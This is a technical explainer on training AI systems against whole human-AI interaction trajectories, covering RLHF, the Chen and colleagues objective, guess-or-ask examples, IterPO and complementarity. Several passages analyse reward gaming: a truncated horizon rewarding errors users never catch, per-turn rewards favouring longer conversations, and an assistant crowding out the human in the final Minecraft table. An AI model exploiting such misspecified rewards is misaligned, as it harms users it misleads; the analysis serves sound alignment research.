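# Optimising Whole Human-AI Interactions Instead of Single Model Outputs: Formal Objectives and Their Difficulties

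## Background: how models are trained on single outputs

After an AI model has learned to predict text, developers use alignment training to adjust it so that it behaves as people want. Most established methods score one output at a time, judging how good an answer is to a given question. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring the whole process of a person and an AI system working together. The paper grew out of a workshop of 70 researchers from machine learning and the social sciences. It presents an argument and a formula, but no training experiment.

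The paper opens with a developer who uses an AI coding assistant. At first the developer relies on its suggestions to move quickly. Then some of the code turns out to be wrong, and the developer becomes cautious, asks for explanations and verifies results. Once the assistant has proved reliable again, the checking may drop off. The example is an illustration, not data, but it shows that a score for one answer has trouble expressing how the answer's value depends on what came before it. If the assistant produces the same ten correct lines of code, without comment, before the errors and just after them, the developer pastes them in the first time but spends twenty minutes testing them the second time. A short explanation would have saved most of those twenty minutes.

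### Policy, reward, trajectory, return, horizon

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards for what it does. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step $t$, the thermostat reads the temperature, which is the state $s_t$, and turns the heater on or off, which is the action $a_t$. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A trajectory, $\tau$, is the full ordered record of states and actions, including a person's actions when a person takes part. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, and the horizon $T$ is the number of steps that count towards it.

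Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the trajectories that the policy produces, which can vary because both the policy and the room may behave randomly. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Values below 1 make later rewards count for less, while $\gamma = 1$ makes all steps count equally.

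If the horizon is too short, the return misses the delayed benefits of an action. Suppose the room starts at 65°F and the heater adds two degrees per step. The thermostat reads 65, 67, 69 and 71, and the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1. With a horizon of four steps and no discounting, the return is 2. With a horizon of two steps, the return is 0, the same as if the heater had stayed off, because the rewards from heating begin only at the third step.

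Language models fit the same scheme, but in the usual training set-up most of the terms shrink.

| Term | Thermostat | Language model trained on single outputs |
|---|---|---|
| State | Current temperature | The prompt, $x$ |
| Action | Heater on or off | The whole response, $y$ |
| Policy | Switching rule | The model, $\pi(y \mid x)$ |
| Reward | 1 near the target, else 0 | One score for the response |
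| Trajectory | All readings and switchings | One prompt and one response |
| Return | Sum over the steps | The same single score |
| Horizon | As many steps as the designer counts | 1 |

A response is itself a sequence, because a language model writes it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that a trainer may treat the response as a single action or spread its reward over the tokens, and that the two views are compatible. Either way, nobody replies between tokens. Even if each token counts as a step, the next state is the text so far plus one more token, so the trajectory still doesn't include a person.

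### Reinforcement learning from human feedback in three steps

After pre-training alone, a model does little more than continue text. Lambert gives one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues with executive orders, a search term and calendar trivia. A model of the same size with further training answers in two sentences and stops. The standard recipe for that further training, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It proceeds from demonstrations to comparisons to optimisation.

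People write demonstrations, which are good answers to sample prompts, and the model is trained to give those answers a high probability. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a student asks how to respond to a professor's email about a delayed assignment. The demonstration is a recommendation to send a polite acknowledgement with a reasonable explanation, with a draft included. According to Lambert, the InstructGPT recipe uses about 10,000 examples for this step.

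For the comparisons, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the student's case, the losing answer suggests saying that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, $\hat r(x, y)$, which is usually a language model with its last part altered to output a single number. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on data from 33,000 prompts.

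People supply choices and the reward model has to supply scores, so training needs an assumption that connects them. That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the judge perceives each answer's score plus some random noise and picks the answer with the higher total. If the noise terms are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the logistic formula.

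If the polite answer has a score of 2.0 and the curt one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people choose the polite answer 82 times in 100. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice, which is 0.20 for the polite answer and 1.70 for the curt one.

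The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82 per cent. As Zeng and colleagues note, many reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well unless someone fixes the score of a reference answer. This does no harm for single outputs, because choosing among answers to one prompt requires only differences. It matters when someone adds up scores over a conversation, because the model's answer influences which prompt comes next, and comparisons between answers to the same prompt do not show whether one point in a conversation is better than another.

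In the optimisation step the model writes answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Since the reward model only approximates what people want, developers also subtract a penalty for drifting from the model they started with:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

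Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained model's probabilities are from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the polite and the curt answer were the only two options and started out equally likely, the polite one would end up with a probability of 82 per cent at $\beta = 1$ and 95 per cent at $\beta = 0.5$. Lowering $\beta$ gives the reward model's scores more influence, including the mistaken ones.

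Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, rearranges this solution to express the difference in reward between two responses in terms of the model's own probabilities. It then fits those probabilities to the comparisons, so it needs no separate reward model. Each training example is still one prompt with two responses.

### The single-output objective and its assumptions

Without the penalty term, the formula that Chen and colleagues take as the core of current alignment is

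$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\hat r(x, y)\big]$$

The policy writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ drawn from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and the response receives a learned score $\hat r$. Training seeks the policy with the highest average score. The learned score is a proxy for $r^*$, the human judgement that nobody observes directly.

Chen and colleagues credit this single-output objective with real improvements in individual answers and find three assumptions in it. First, it assumes that preferences are static, so $\hat r$ is the same function before and after the developer has run into errors. Second, it treats outputs as isolated, scoring each response by itself and ignoring what happens afterwards. Third, it assumes that the reward depends only on the model's output, which leaves the human mainly to supply labels. Code therefore receives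 the same score whether the developer tests it carefully or pastes it in unread.

These assumptions are not equally restrictive. Including the conversation so far in the prompt $x$ relaxes the static assumption, at least for what the developer has put into words. Distrust that the developer never types is still missing from the context, but a reward model could learn that an explanation deserves a higher score after the developer has complained about a bug. Demonstration data already include earlier turns in this way. Lambert describes how trainers may split a conversation of $N$ turns into separate examples, each with one response to predict, the earlier turns as context and the later turns left out.

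However much context a prompt includes, it can't include what happens after the model answers. In the standard set-up Lambert describes, the next prompt comes from the dataset and doesn't depend on the model's completion. In the developer's case, the next prompt is distrustful because the assistant's previous answer was bad. Treating outputs in isolation is therefore the most damaging assumption. Leaving out the human's actions is almost as damaging, because the developer's checking determines whether a wrong answer wastes a minute or a week.

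### How far current practice still fits

Chen and colleagues write as though this picture covered most of alignment. Sources from 2025 and 2026 largely support this view for the part of training that learns from human preferences. Zeng and colleagues still teach the three steps as the standard process. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert writes that the horizon of RLHF is often one step, though a trainer can model several turns as a longer problem. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, describes a general training stage that scores responses for correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on the task, using both fixed rules and reward models. That stage also uses answers written by human experts as anchors, because optimising on purely model-generated text tended to produce verbose and formulaic prose.

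Preference learning has become a smaller part of training, though. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the change to tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as mathematics and code, which made reinforcement learning central to reasoning models like OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate expert models for mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following. Each is trained on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning against success criteria for its own field, and a final stage merges them into one model.

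Agent training in particular no longer uses the one-step format. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares the two formally. In preference training, $T = 1$, so the episode ends after one prompt, one response and one score. In agent training, $T > 1$, the environment changes in response to each action, and the return adds up rewards over time. The agent typically receives a reward for completing the task, perhaps smaller rewards for progress, and zero otherwise. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) uses only a single reward for success at the end of its tool-calling and coding tasks.

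Developers in 2026 therefore train models on more than single outputs, but many steps with tools differ from many steps with a person. When a coding agent writes a function, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again, training over this long trajectory credits early actions for late results. However, the test suite returns the same result for the same code however many bad attempts came before, whereas a person may grow suspicious or stop reading. Zhang and colleagues' formalism treats user messages, like tool results, as incoming signals, so a person can be part of the environment, but the reward is based on the task. They also place training for human values outside the main scope of their survey.

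Some methods do train models over many steps of interaction, usually with a program as the other party. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) lists methods such as SWEET-RL and UserRL, which train agents in conversation with a language model that plays the user. It is hard to know whether the largest developers go further in private. Lambert remarks that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, so published recipes are the only evidence.

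The 2026 proposal has more precedent than its contrast with single outputs suggests. In the early system TAMER, people scored an agent's actions as it performed them, and the agent learned from a model of those scores. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues ran the experiment behind modern RLHF, in which people compared short stretches of trajectory, shown as clips of an agent playing Atari games. The single response became the usual unit when researchers applied the method to language models, from 2019 onwards. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues began a parallel line of work on assistance games in 2016 with *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which a human and a machine share a reward that only the human knows at the start. Multi-turn versions of RLHF have since widened the unit from the response to the conversation. Chen and colleagues count these as progress but object that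 they still mainly optimise what people like in a conversation, and not how the joint work turns out. Their own objective sums rewards over the whole interaction, as agent training does, and makes each reward depend on the human's action as well as the AI's.

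## The trajectory objective, term by term

Chen and colleagues propose to choose the AI system's policy by solving

$$\max_{\theta}\; J(\theta), \qquad J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T\big], \qquad r_t = r^*(x_t,\, a_t^{H},\, a_t^{AI};\; \tau_{<t})$$

$J$ is the expected return, as it was for the thermostat, here with $\gamma = 1$. Unlike the thermostat's reward, this reward depends on what the person did at that step and on everything that happened before it.

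| Symbol | Meaning | With the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| $x_t$ | The observable context at step $t$ | The open file, the latest test results |
| $a_t^{H}$ | The human's action | Prompting, verifying, editing code |
| $a_t^{AI}$ | The AI's action | Writing code, or first expressing uncertainty |
| $\tau_{<t}$ | The record of all earlier steps | Past suggestions and which of them failed |
| $r^*$ | The true value of the step, a joint reward | Progress towards correct, maintainable code |
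| $\pi_\theta$ | The AI's policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$ | The model and its weights |
| $T$ | The horizon | One bug fix, or a year of work |

As before, nobody observes $r^*$ directly, so training would need an approximation. Chen and colleagues also use $r^*$ to define complementarity, where a step earns more with both parties acting than with either one alone. They write the AI's policy as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau_{<t})$. Read literally, this omits $x_t$, which contains the request the AI is answering, so it is sensible to read the policy as also conditioned on $x_t$.

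Some evidence suggests that the interaction history is useful. Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MindCopilot*, simulated a writing assistant that offers continuations of a text. DeepSeek-V3.2 had an estimated acceptance rate of 7.0 per cent when given only the nearby text and 10.4 per cent when also given the interaction history. The estimates come from a language model that stands in for a human writer and applies a sequence of criteria. Its judgements matched those of experts in 69 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

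### The human's unobserved state

Alongside the objective, Chen and colleagues define $z_t$, a collaborator's latent state (goals, beliefs, expertise and mental models), which does not appear in the formula. In the opening example, the developer's distrust after a run of bad code is part of $z_t$. This distrust affects whether the developer tests the next suggestion, and the assistant can only infer it from what the developer types and does.

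The reward as written does not take $z_t$ as an argument, although the value of an answer depends on what the person wanted, and two developers can type the same words after the same history and mean different things. Treating $r^*$ as an average over the people who would have produced a given record solves this problem. If 60 per cent of them want one thing and 40 per cent want another, and an answer is worth 1 to the first group and 0 to the second, then $r^*$ for that answer is 0.6. The expected return is the same as if the reward had used each person's real goal. The average does not change with the AI's policy, because the AI chooses on the basis of the same record and its choices carry no further information about the person. It does depend on the population, so a product that attracts a different kind of user needs a different $r^*$.

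### The part of the trajectory that training changes

Chen and colleagues state that the distribution of trajectories depends jointly on human and AI actions, and leave it there. The chain rule of probability splits it into factors. If the AI acts first at each step and the human then reacts, the probability of a trajectory together with the latent states is

$$p_\theta(\tau, z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \underbrace{P(x_t, z_t \mid \tau_{<t}, z_{<t})}_{\text{environment}} \; \underbrace{\pi_\theta(a_t^{AI} \mid x_t, \tau_{<t})}_{\text{AI policy}} \; \underbrace{\pi_H(a_t^{H} \mid x_t, a_t^{AI}, \tau_{<t}, z_t)}_{\text{human policy}}$$

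The environment factor covers whatever neither party chooses, such as test results, and also how the person's state moves from one step to the next. The human policy $\pi_H$ gives the probability of each human action. Only the middle factor contains $\theta$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to $\theta$ removes the other two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^{AI} \mid x_t, \tau_{<t})\right]$$

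To follow this gradient, a developer records many interactions and makes the actions the AI took in the successful ones more likely. The developer doesn't need a formula for how people behave, since the interactions can be recorded with real people or a good imitation of them.

Training doesn't change the human policy, but it still changes what people do, because it changes the situations they respond to. A developer whose fixed habit is to test code after every error will test less when the assistant makes fewer errors.

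Fang and colleagues use a similar split. In their model, the assistant proposes a continuation $a_t$, the writer accepts, edits or rejects it through an action $u_t$, and the document moves to its next state $s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t, u_t)$. The text changes only through the writer's action. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, instead treat the user as part of the environment, so the user's next message is the next observation. For a fixed human policy, the two versions give the same optimal AI policy, because one can multiply the human and environment factors together. A separate symbol for the human action is useful when someone wants to reward that action or calculate what happens if people start behaving differently.

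### The guess-or-ask example

A user asks an assistant to add last year's sales to a report. "Last year" means the calendar year with probability 0.6 and the financial year with probability 0.4. The assistant can guess and fill in the figures, or ask which year the user means. The returns below are invented for illustration.

| What happens | Return |
|---|---|
| The assistant guesses right | 1 |
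| It guesses wrong and the user notices | 0.7 |
| It guesses wrong and the user does not notice | −1 |
| It asks, then fills in the right figures | 0.85 |

When the AI guesses wrong, the user either catches the error, which then has to be corrected, or passes on false figures. Asking interrupts the user but leads to the right figures. In the notation above, $z_1$ includes the user's intended year and attentiveness, $a_1^{AI}$ is the choice to guess or ask, and $a_1^{H}$ includes catching an error. The checking rate $q$ is the probability that the user notices a wrong answer.

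If the assistant guesses the likelier reading, the expected return is

$$V_{\text{guess}}(q) = 0.6 \cdot 1 + 0.4\,\big[0.7q - (1 - q)\big] = 0.2 + 0.68q$$

Guessing the financial year gives $-0.2 + 1.02q$, which is lower than guessing the calendar year for every possible $q$, so we can ignore it. If the user notices half of all wrong answers, guessing the calendar year gives 0.54, well below the 0.85 for asking. If the user notices all of them, it gives 0.88, which is 0.03 more than asking. The two are equal when $0.2 + 0.68q = 0.85$, at $q$ of about 0.956.

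So the better action for the AI depends on what the human does. A single-output reward $\hat r(x, y)$ has to give the guess the same value for all users, but the average checking rate is still enough to find the best single action for all of them, because the value of guessing is linear in $q$. Suppose half the users notice every error and the other half notice none. Asking everyone returns 0.85. A policy that could recognise the careful users from their history would guess for them and ask the rest, averaging 0.865. With these payoffs, adapting to the individual adds 0.015, whereas switching from guessing to asking adds 0.31 and requires only an objective that includes what happens after the answer.

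The problem also occurs outside toy examples. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) observe that language models often answer an ambiguous question as if it had only one meaning. They suspect the labelling is the cause, though they have not tested this directly, because people who rank single responses tend to prefer a complete but presumptuous answer to a clarifying question that settles nothing by itself. They propose labelling the response after the conversation has continued. A simulated user replies to the clarifying question, the model answers, and the label depends on whether that answer is the one the user expected.

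On factual questions, many of them ambiguous, models trained this way had F1 scores 4 to 5 per cent higher than models trained on ordinary single-turn preferences, across three base models. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that were expected with the share of expected answers that the model gave. The models also became about 3 per cent more accurate in deciding when a clarifying question was needed.

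Their labels still ignore whether the user catches a wrong answer, so $q$ has no effect. A direct answer is scored by the share of users whose expected answer it matches, and a question by the share who get their expected answer after replying. For the sales report, the direct answer scores 0.6 and the question scores 1. The only penalty for asking is that ties go to the direct answer. Under this rule, the assistant should ask even a user who catches every wrong answer, although the payoffs above favour guessing for that user.

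### Scoring one output by what follows from it

The example doesn't require a new training algorithm. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. For the user with $q = 0.5$, the Q-values are 0.54 for guessing and 0.85 for asking. If a developer replaces the reward model's scores with these Q-values, an optimiser that handles one response at a time will learn to ask.

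Jiang and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose a new policy $\pi'$ does at least as well as $\pi$ in every situation, measured by the Q-values of the old policy. Then $\pi'$ has at least as high an expected return over the whole interaction, from any starting point. The proof rests on an identity known as the performance difference lemma:

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) = V^{\pi}(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[g(s_t)\big], \qquad g(s) = \sum_a \big(\pi'(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)\, Q^{\pi}(s, a)$$

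$V$ is the expected return from the start $s_0$, and $g(s)$ is the one-step improvement in situation $s$. The lemma adds up these improvements over the situations the new policy reaches, with later steps weighted less. If $g$ is never negative, the total is not negative either.

Single-output and trajectory objectives therefore differ in what the developer scores, and the algorithm can be the same. A reward model that predicts how much people like a response on its own produces a single-output objective. If the same kind of reward model instead predicts how the rest of the interaction will go, single-output training can pursue the trajectory objective. The boundary is blurry in practice, since a labeller who imagines what the user will do with an answer is already estimating a Q-value, and the labels of Zhang and colleagues are in effect Q-values with a two-turn horizon.

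The equivalence holds only while the Q-values match the current policy, because each policy has its own Q-values. Suppose an early version of the assistant sometimes asks which year the user means but then ignores the reply and fills in calendar-year figures anyway. Asking gains nothing and incurs the 0.15 interruption penalty, so with $q = 0.5$ it is worth $0.54 - 0.15 = 0.39$. Guessing without asking is worth 0.54, so these scores favour not asking. In the same round of training, the assistant can also learn to use the reply when it has one, because that is worth 1 and ignoring it is worth 0.54 on average. Asking is then worth $1 - 0.15 = 0.85$. If the developer re-estimates the Q-values, the assistant will switch to asking, but with the old values it will keep guessing indefinitely.

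Jiang and colleagues build the re-estimation into their method, IterPO. The developer deploys the current model, logs complete conversations, fits a reward model to the returns that followed each response, trains the model against those scores with a standard single-response algorithm, and deploys it again. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the Q-values are reliable only for actions the deployed policy takes. In the sales report example, the assistant no longer asks after the first round, so the new logs contain no data on asking. They suggest collecting data with a more varied policy, for instance by prompting the model to use random tones and lengths, although data from a different policy then need a statistical correction.

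Their test used six negotiation games, such as haggling over a second-hand item, with 400 conversations in each of four rounds. On new scenarios, IterPO had the highest return in five of the six games. Compared with a version that trained each turn as a separate problem, scoring by later consequences raised the return from 0.58 to 0.70 in a game about dividing books, hats and balls. It made almost no difference in the second-hand sale (0.55 against 0.54), and the return was slightly lower in a game about camping supplies, so the benefit depended on the task. The other party in every game was an unchanging language model, which is the easiest kind of partner to estimate Q-values for.

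Errors in those estimates matter more over long interactions. Jiang and colleagues show that if every estimated Q-value is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, even a perfect one-step optimiser with no penalty for drifting from the old policy could lower the true return by up to $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At their discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.01 could lower the return by up to 0.2.

### A form that fits any behaviour

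The objective looks like a substantive claim about how AI systems ought to act. By itself it is not one. Take any policy $\mu$ that picks a definite action after each history, and define

$$r_\mu(x_t, a_t^{H}, a_t^{AI}; \tau_{<t}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t^{AI} = \mu(x_t, \tau_{<t}) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy $\mu$ earns 1 at every step, for a return of $T$, and no policy can earn more. This is true whether $\mu$ is an excellent assistant, puts a bug into every tenth function, or answers every request with the word "yes". Each of these policies therefore maximises an expected sum of joint, history-dependent rewards.

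The observation is familiar from the debate on whether intelligent agents must have goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates it with a creature that only twitches yet still maximises some utility function, then argues against the conclusion that others have drawn from it. For rewards, the construction does not need the history. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that any policy with one fixed action per state is optimal under some reward that depends only on the current state and action (a Markovian reward). They call this test of what a reward can express "rather trivial". They prefer the stricter test of whether a reward can put all policies in the right order, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so it matters how the others are ranked.

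By the stricter test, the history-dependent form can express more than a Markovian reward, though it still has limits. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise, although the second has the higher average. They prove that Markovian rewards generally cannot express such caution. A history-dependent reward can express it by giving nothing until the last step and then the square root of the total. The reliable policy then scores about 2.24, and the gamble averages about 1.66. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) also attributes its examples of inexpressible tasks to the Markov restriction, and it leaves history-based rewards aside.

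Expected return still cannot represent some other orderings of policies. Suppose one policy gives novices a return of 1 and experts a return of 0, and another does the reverse. A developer who cares most about the worse-off group would prefer to toss a coin between the two at the start of each interaction, which gives each group 0.5 on average. No expected return can rank the coin toss above both policies, even if rewards depend on history, because the coin toss's expected return is the average of theirs.

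A restriction on $r^*$, stated before training, gives the objective content. For coding, Chen and colleagues name correct, maintainable code and appropriate human oversight as the outcomes that count, but they do not turn these into a function. The payoffs in the guess-or-ask example have content because they depend on whether the figures are right and whether the user catches an error, so the best action changes when $q$ changes. Under $r_\mu$, the human's action makes no difference, and the best policy is the same whoever the human is.

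### Human policy, ending and horizon

Even with an agreed $r^*$, the formula leaves three things open that can reverse how it ranks models. One is whether the human policy stays fixed. The formula maximises over $\theta$ alone and so treats $\pi_H$ as given, while Chen and colleagues argue throughout that human and model behaviour evolve together. These positions are partly compatible. Since $\pi_H$ takes the history and the latent state as inputs, a developer who grows cautious after errors and relaxes after successes can be following one fixed policy.

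Part of the tension remains, because people may change their rule as they get used to a new model. The human factor in the logged data then no longer matches the human factor after deployment. If an assistant learned to guess from users who caught every error, and those users come to catch only 80 per cent, the value of guessing drops from 0.88 to 0.744 and asking would have been better. The guarantee of Jiang and colleagues assumes that the other party's behaviour stays the same. Their repeated rounds of data collection would pick up a slow change one round late, but would not show whether the assistant had caused it.

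The formula also sums up to a fixed $T$ and has no stopping rule, though real users can leave at any point. If each pleasant turn gets a reward of 0.1, an assistant that solves the problem in two turns gets 0.2 in total, while one that drags it out to ten gets 1.0. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by rewarding only the final outcome and discounting that reward by a factor of 0.9 per turn. Their trained models reached agreement in fewer turns, and the final deals were better even before discounting.

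As a side effect, discounting can make the assistant guess when asking is still better by the original payoffs. In the guess-or-ask example, suppose that the interruption subtracts 0.15 and the correction subtracts 0.3 at the first step, while the right figures add 1 a step later. At a discount of 0.9, the value of asking falls to 0.75 and the value of guessing becomes $0.2 + 0.64q$. The value of $q$ above which the assistant guesses falls from 0.956 to 0.859, so it would stop asking users whose $q$ lies between the two.

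The horizon matters most when harm arrives late. An unnoticed error in the sales report may do its damage a month after the conversation ends. If the developer counts rewards only up to the end of the conversation, that case looks like a satisfied user and earns 1 where it should have earned −1. The value of guessing becomes

$$0.6 + 0.4\,\big[0.7q + (1 - q)\big] = 1 - 0.12q$$

This is at least 0.88 for every $q$, so guessing always beats asking. The dependence on $q$ has also changed sign, so the measured return is now highest with users who never check anything.

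## Joint reward and complementarity

A joint reward scores the user and the model together, so in the guess-or-ask example, the return on a wrong guess depends on whether the user notices it. A high joint reward doesn't show that the two should have worked together, since one of them might have done as well alone.

Chen and colleagues define complementarity by comparing three rewards at the same history:

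$$r^*(x_t, a_t^{H}, a_t^{AI}; \tau_{<t}) \;>\; \max\Big\{ r^*(x_t, a_t^{H}, \varnothing; \tau_{<t}),\;\; r^*(x_t, \varnothing, a_t^{AI}; \tau_{<t}) \Big\}$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ marks an absent party, so the two rewards on the right are for the human alone and the AI alone, in that order. The inequality tests whether a step benefited from having both parties, and is not part of their training objective.

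### What it means for a party to be absent

Read literally, the inequality removes one party and keeps the other's action unchanged, which makes the test too easy to pass. Suppose the assistant asks which year the user means and the user replies "the calendar year". The question is worth 0 without a user to answer it, as is the reply without an assistant to act on it. Any positive joint reward therefore passes the test.

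Suppose a user without an assistant would look up the figures herself, which is worth 0.7 because the figures are right but take her an hour. The assistant alone would guess the calendar year with nobody to check, which is worth 0.2. Asking is worth 0.85, more than either. If the assistant guesses and the user notices half of all errors, the result is worth 0.54. This passes the literal test, because it is more than an unchecked guess (0.2) or checking without an assistant (0). But the user would have got 0.7 alone. The comparison is only useful if each party acts as it would when alone.

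Another difficulty arises when a step is simply right or wrong. Suppose a person would classify only the first of two images correctly, an AI would classify only the second correctly, and together they classify both correctly. The pair doesn't beat its better member on either image, because that member was already right. Over both images, however, the pair scores 100 per cent and each member alone scores 50. Experiments on human-AI teams measure such averages, and the scores below are also averages.

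### Estimating the two missing rewards

A log of joint work contains neither of the rewards on the right-hand side. If a programmer always has the assistant switched on, the log does not reveal how well they program without it. Even if they sometimes switch it off, the log can be misleading, because people may do so for the tasks they find easy.

Withholding the AI at random solves this problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studies bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random subset of hearings. In each hearing, the judge either released the arrestee without a deposit or demanded cash bail. A decision counts as correct if the judge demands cash from an arrestee who would otherwise miss court or commit a new crime, or releases one who would not.

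When the judge demands cash, nobody finds out what the arrestee would have done if released. The judge's error rate is therefore unknown, both with and without the algorithm, but the difference between the two rates is not. The wrongly bailed are all the people who would have behaved well, minus those whom the judge released and who did behave well. So

$$\text{error rate} = P(\text{released, offended}) - P(\text{released, behaved}) + P(\text{would behave if released})$$

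The first two terms are in the court records. The third is the same in both groups, so it cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. It is the same because recommendations were randomly assigned to hearings, provided that a recommendation affects arrestees only through the judge's decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges agreed with the algorithm about 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw its recommendation, but were no more accurate.

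The AI-alone score is harder to obtain here, because no court let the algorithm decide. Where the judge released someone, the outcome shows whether the algorithm's advice was right. Where the judge demanded cash and the algorithm would have released the person (9.4 per cent of hearings without a recommendation), we don't know which decision was right, so the score can only be estimated as a range. The range was narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone made more errors than the judge about missed court dates and new violent crime.

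For a coding assistant, the AI-alone score is easier to measure than the human-alone score, because a developer can run the model on a copy of the task. The developer can measure the human-alone score by switching the assistant off for random tasks, but the result only describes programmers who have already worked with it for months.

### How lost skill can pass the test

Consider a person who relies on an AI for a long time and loses skill. The scores are invented.

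| | Human alone | AI alone | Pair | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Fails by 0.05 |
| After long reliance | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Holds by 0.2 |

The pair's work has become worse, yet the condition now holds because the human's own score has fallen much further than the pair's. The test correctly shows that this person now needs the AI, but it doesn't take into account how the person came to need it.

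Whole-episode baselines include that history. Each one starts at the beginning and lets the party work alone throughout:

$$V(\text{human and AI}) > \max\big\{V(\text{human alone}),\; V(\text{AI alone})\big\}$$

Suppose there are 100 tasks, 20 at the early scores and 80 at the later ones. The pair earns $20 \times 0.75 + 80 \times 0.7 = 71$. A person who never had the AI keeps the original skill and earns 80, and the AI alone earns 50. The pair therefore earns 9 less than that person over the episode, although it passes the one-step test on 80 of the 100 tasks.

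The opposite can happen with an AI that teaches. Suppose a learner scores 0.4 per task alone and the AI scores 0.3. Explanations slow the work down, so the pair scores 0.35 on each of the first 20 tasks. After those tasks, the learner could score 0.8 alone, and the pair scores 0.75 on each of the other 80. The condition fails at every step because the pair always scores less than the learner could alone at that point. Yet the pair earns 67 in total, while the learner would have earned 40 without the AI, assuming no improvement, and the AI would have earned 30 alone.

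Complementarity at each step is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a good trajectory. The one-step baseline starts from a history that the person and the AI produced together, so it already includes any effect the AI has had on the person's skill. Chen and colleagues note that earlier work on human-AI collaboration considers complementarity only for a single time step. Their own condition adds the history but still compares one step at a time. Their objective avoids the problem because it adds up joint rewards and does not reward the gap between the pair's performance and that of each member alone. Training an AI to widen that gap would reward it for making people worse at their work.

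Whole-episode baselines are hard to collect because some people have to go without the AI for the entire episode, not just for an afternoon.

### Shared, own-action and marginal rewards

A developer who can measure the joint result must still choose what score to give the AI during training. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) faced this choice in *AssistanceZero*, which uses a version of Minecraft where an assistant helps build a house whose plan only the human can see. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1. The table shows three possible rewards, using invented numbers of correct blocks laid in a fixed time. The last column subtracts the 7 blocks that the human would have laid alone.

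| What the assistant does | Human's blocks | AI's blocks | Shared reward | Own-action reward | Marginal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Stands in the human's way and builds | 1 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

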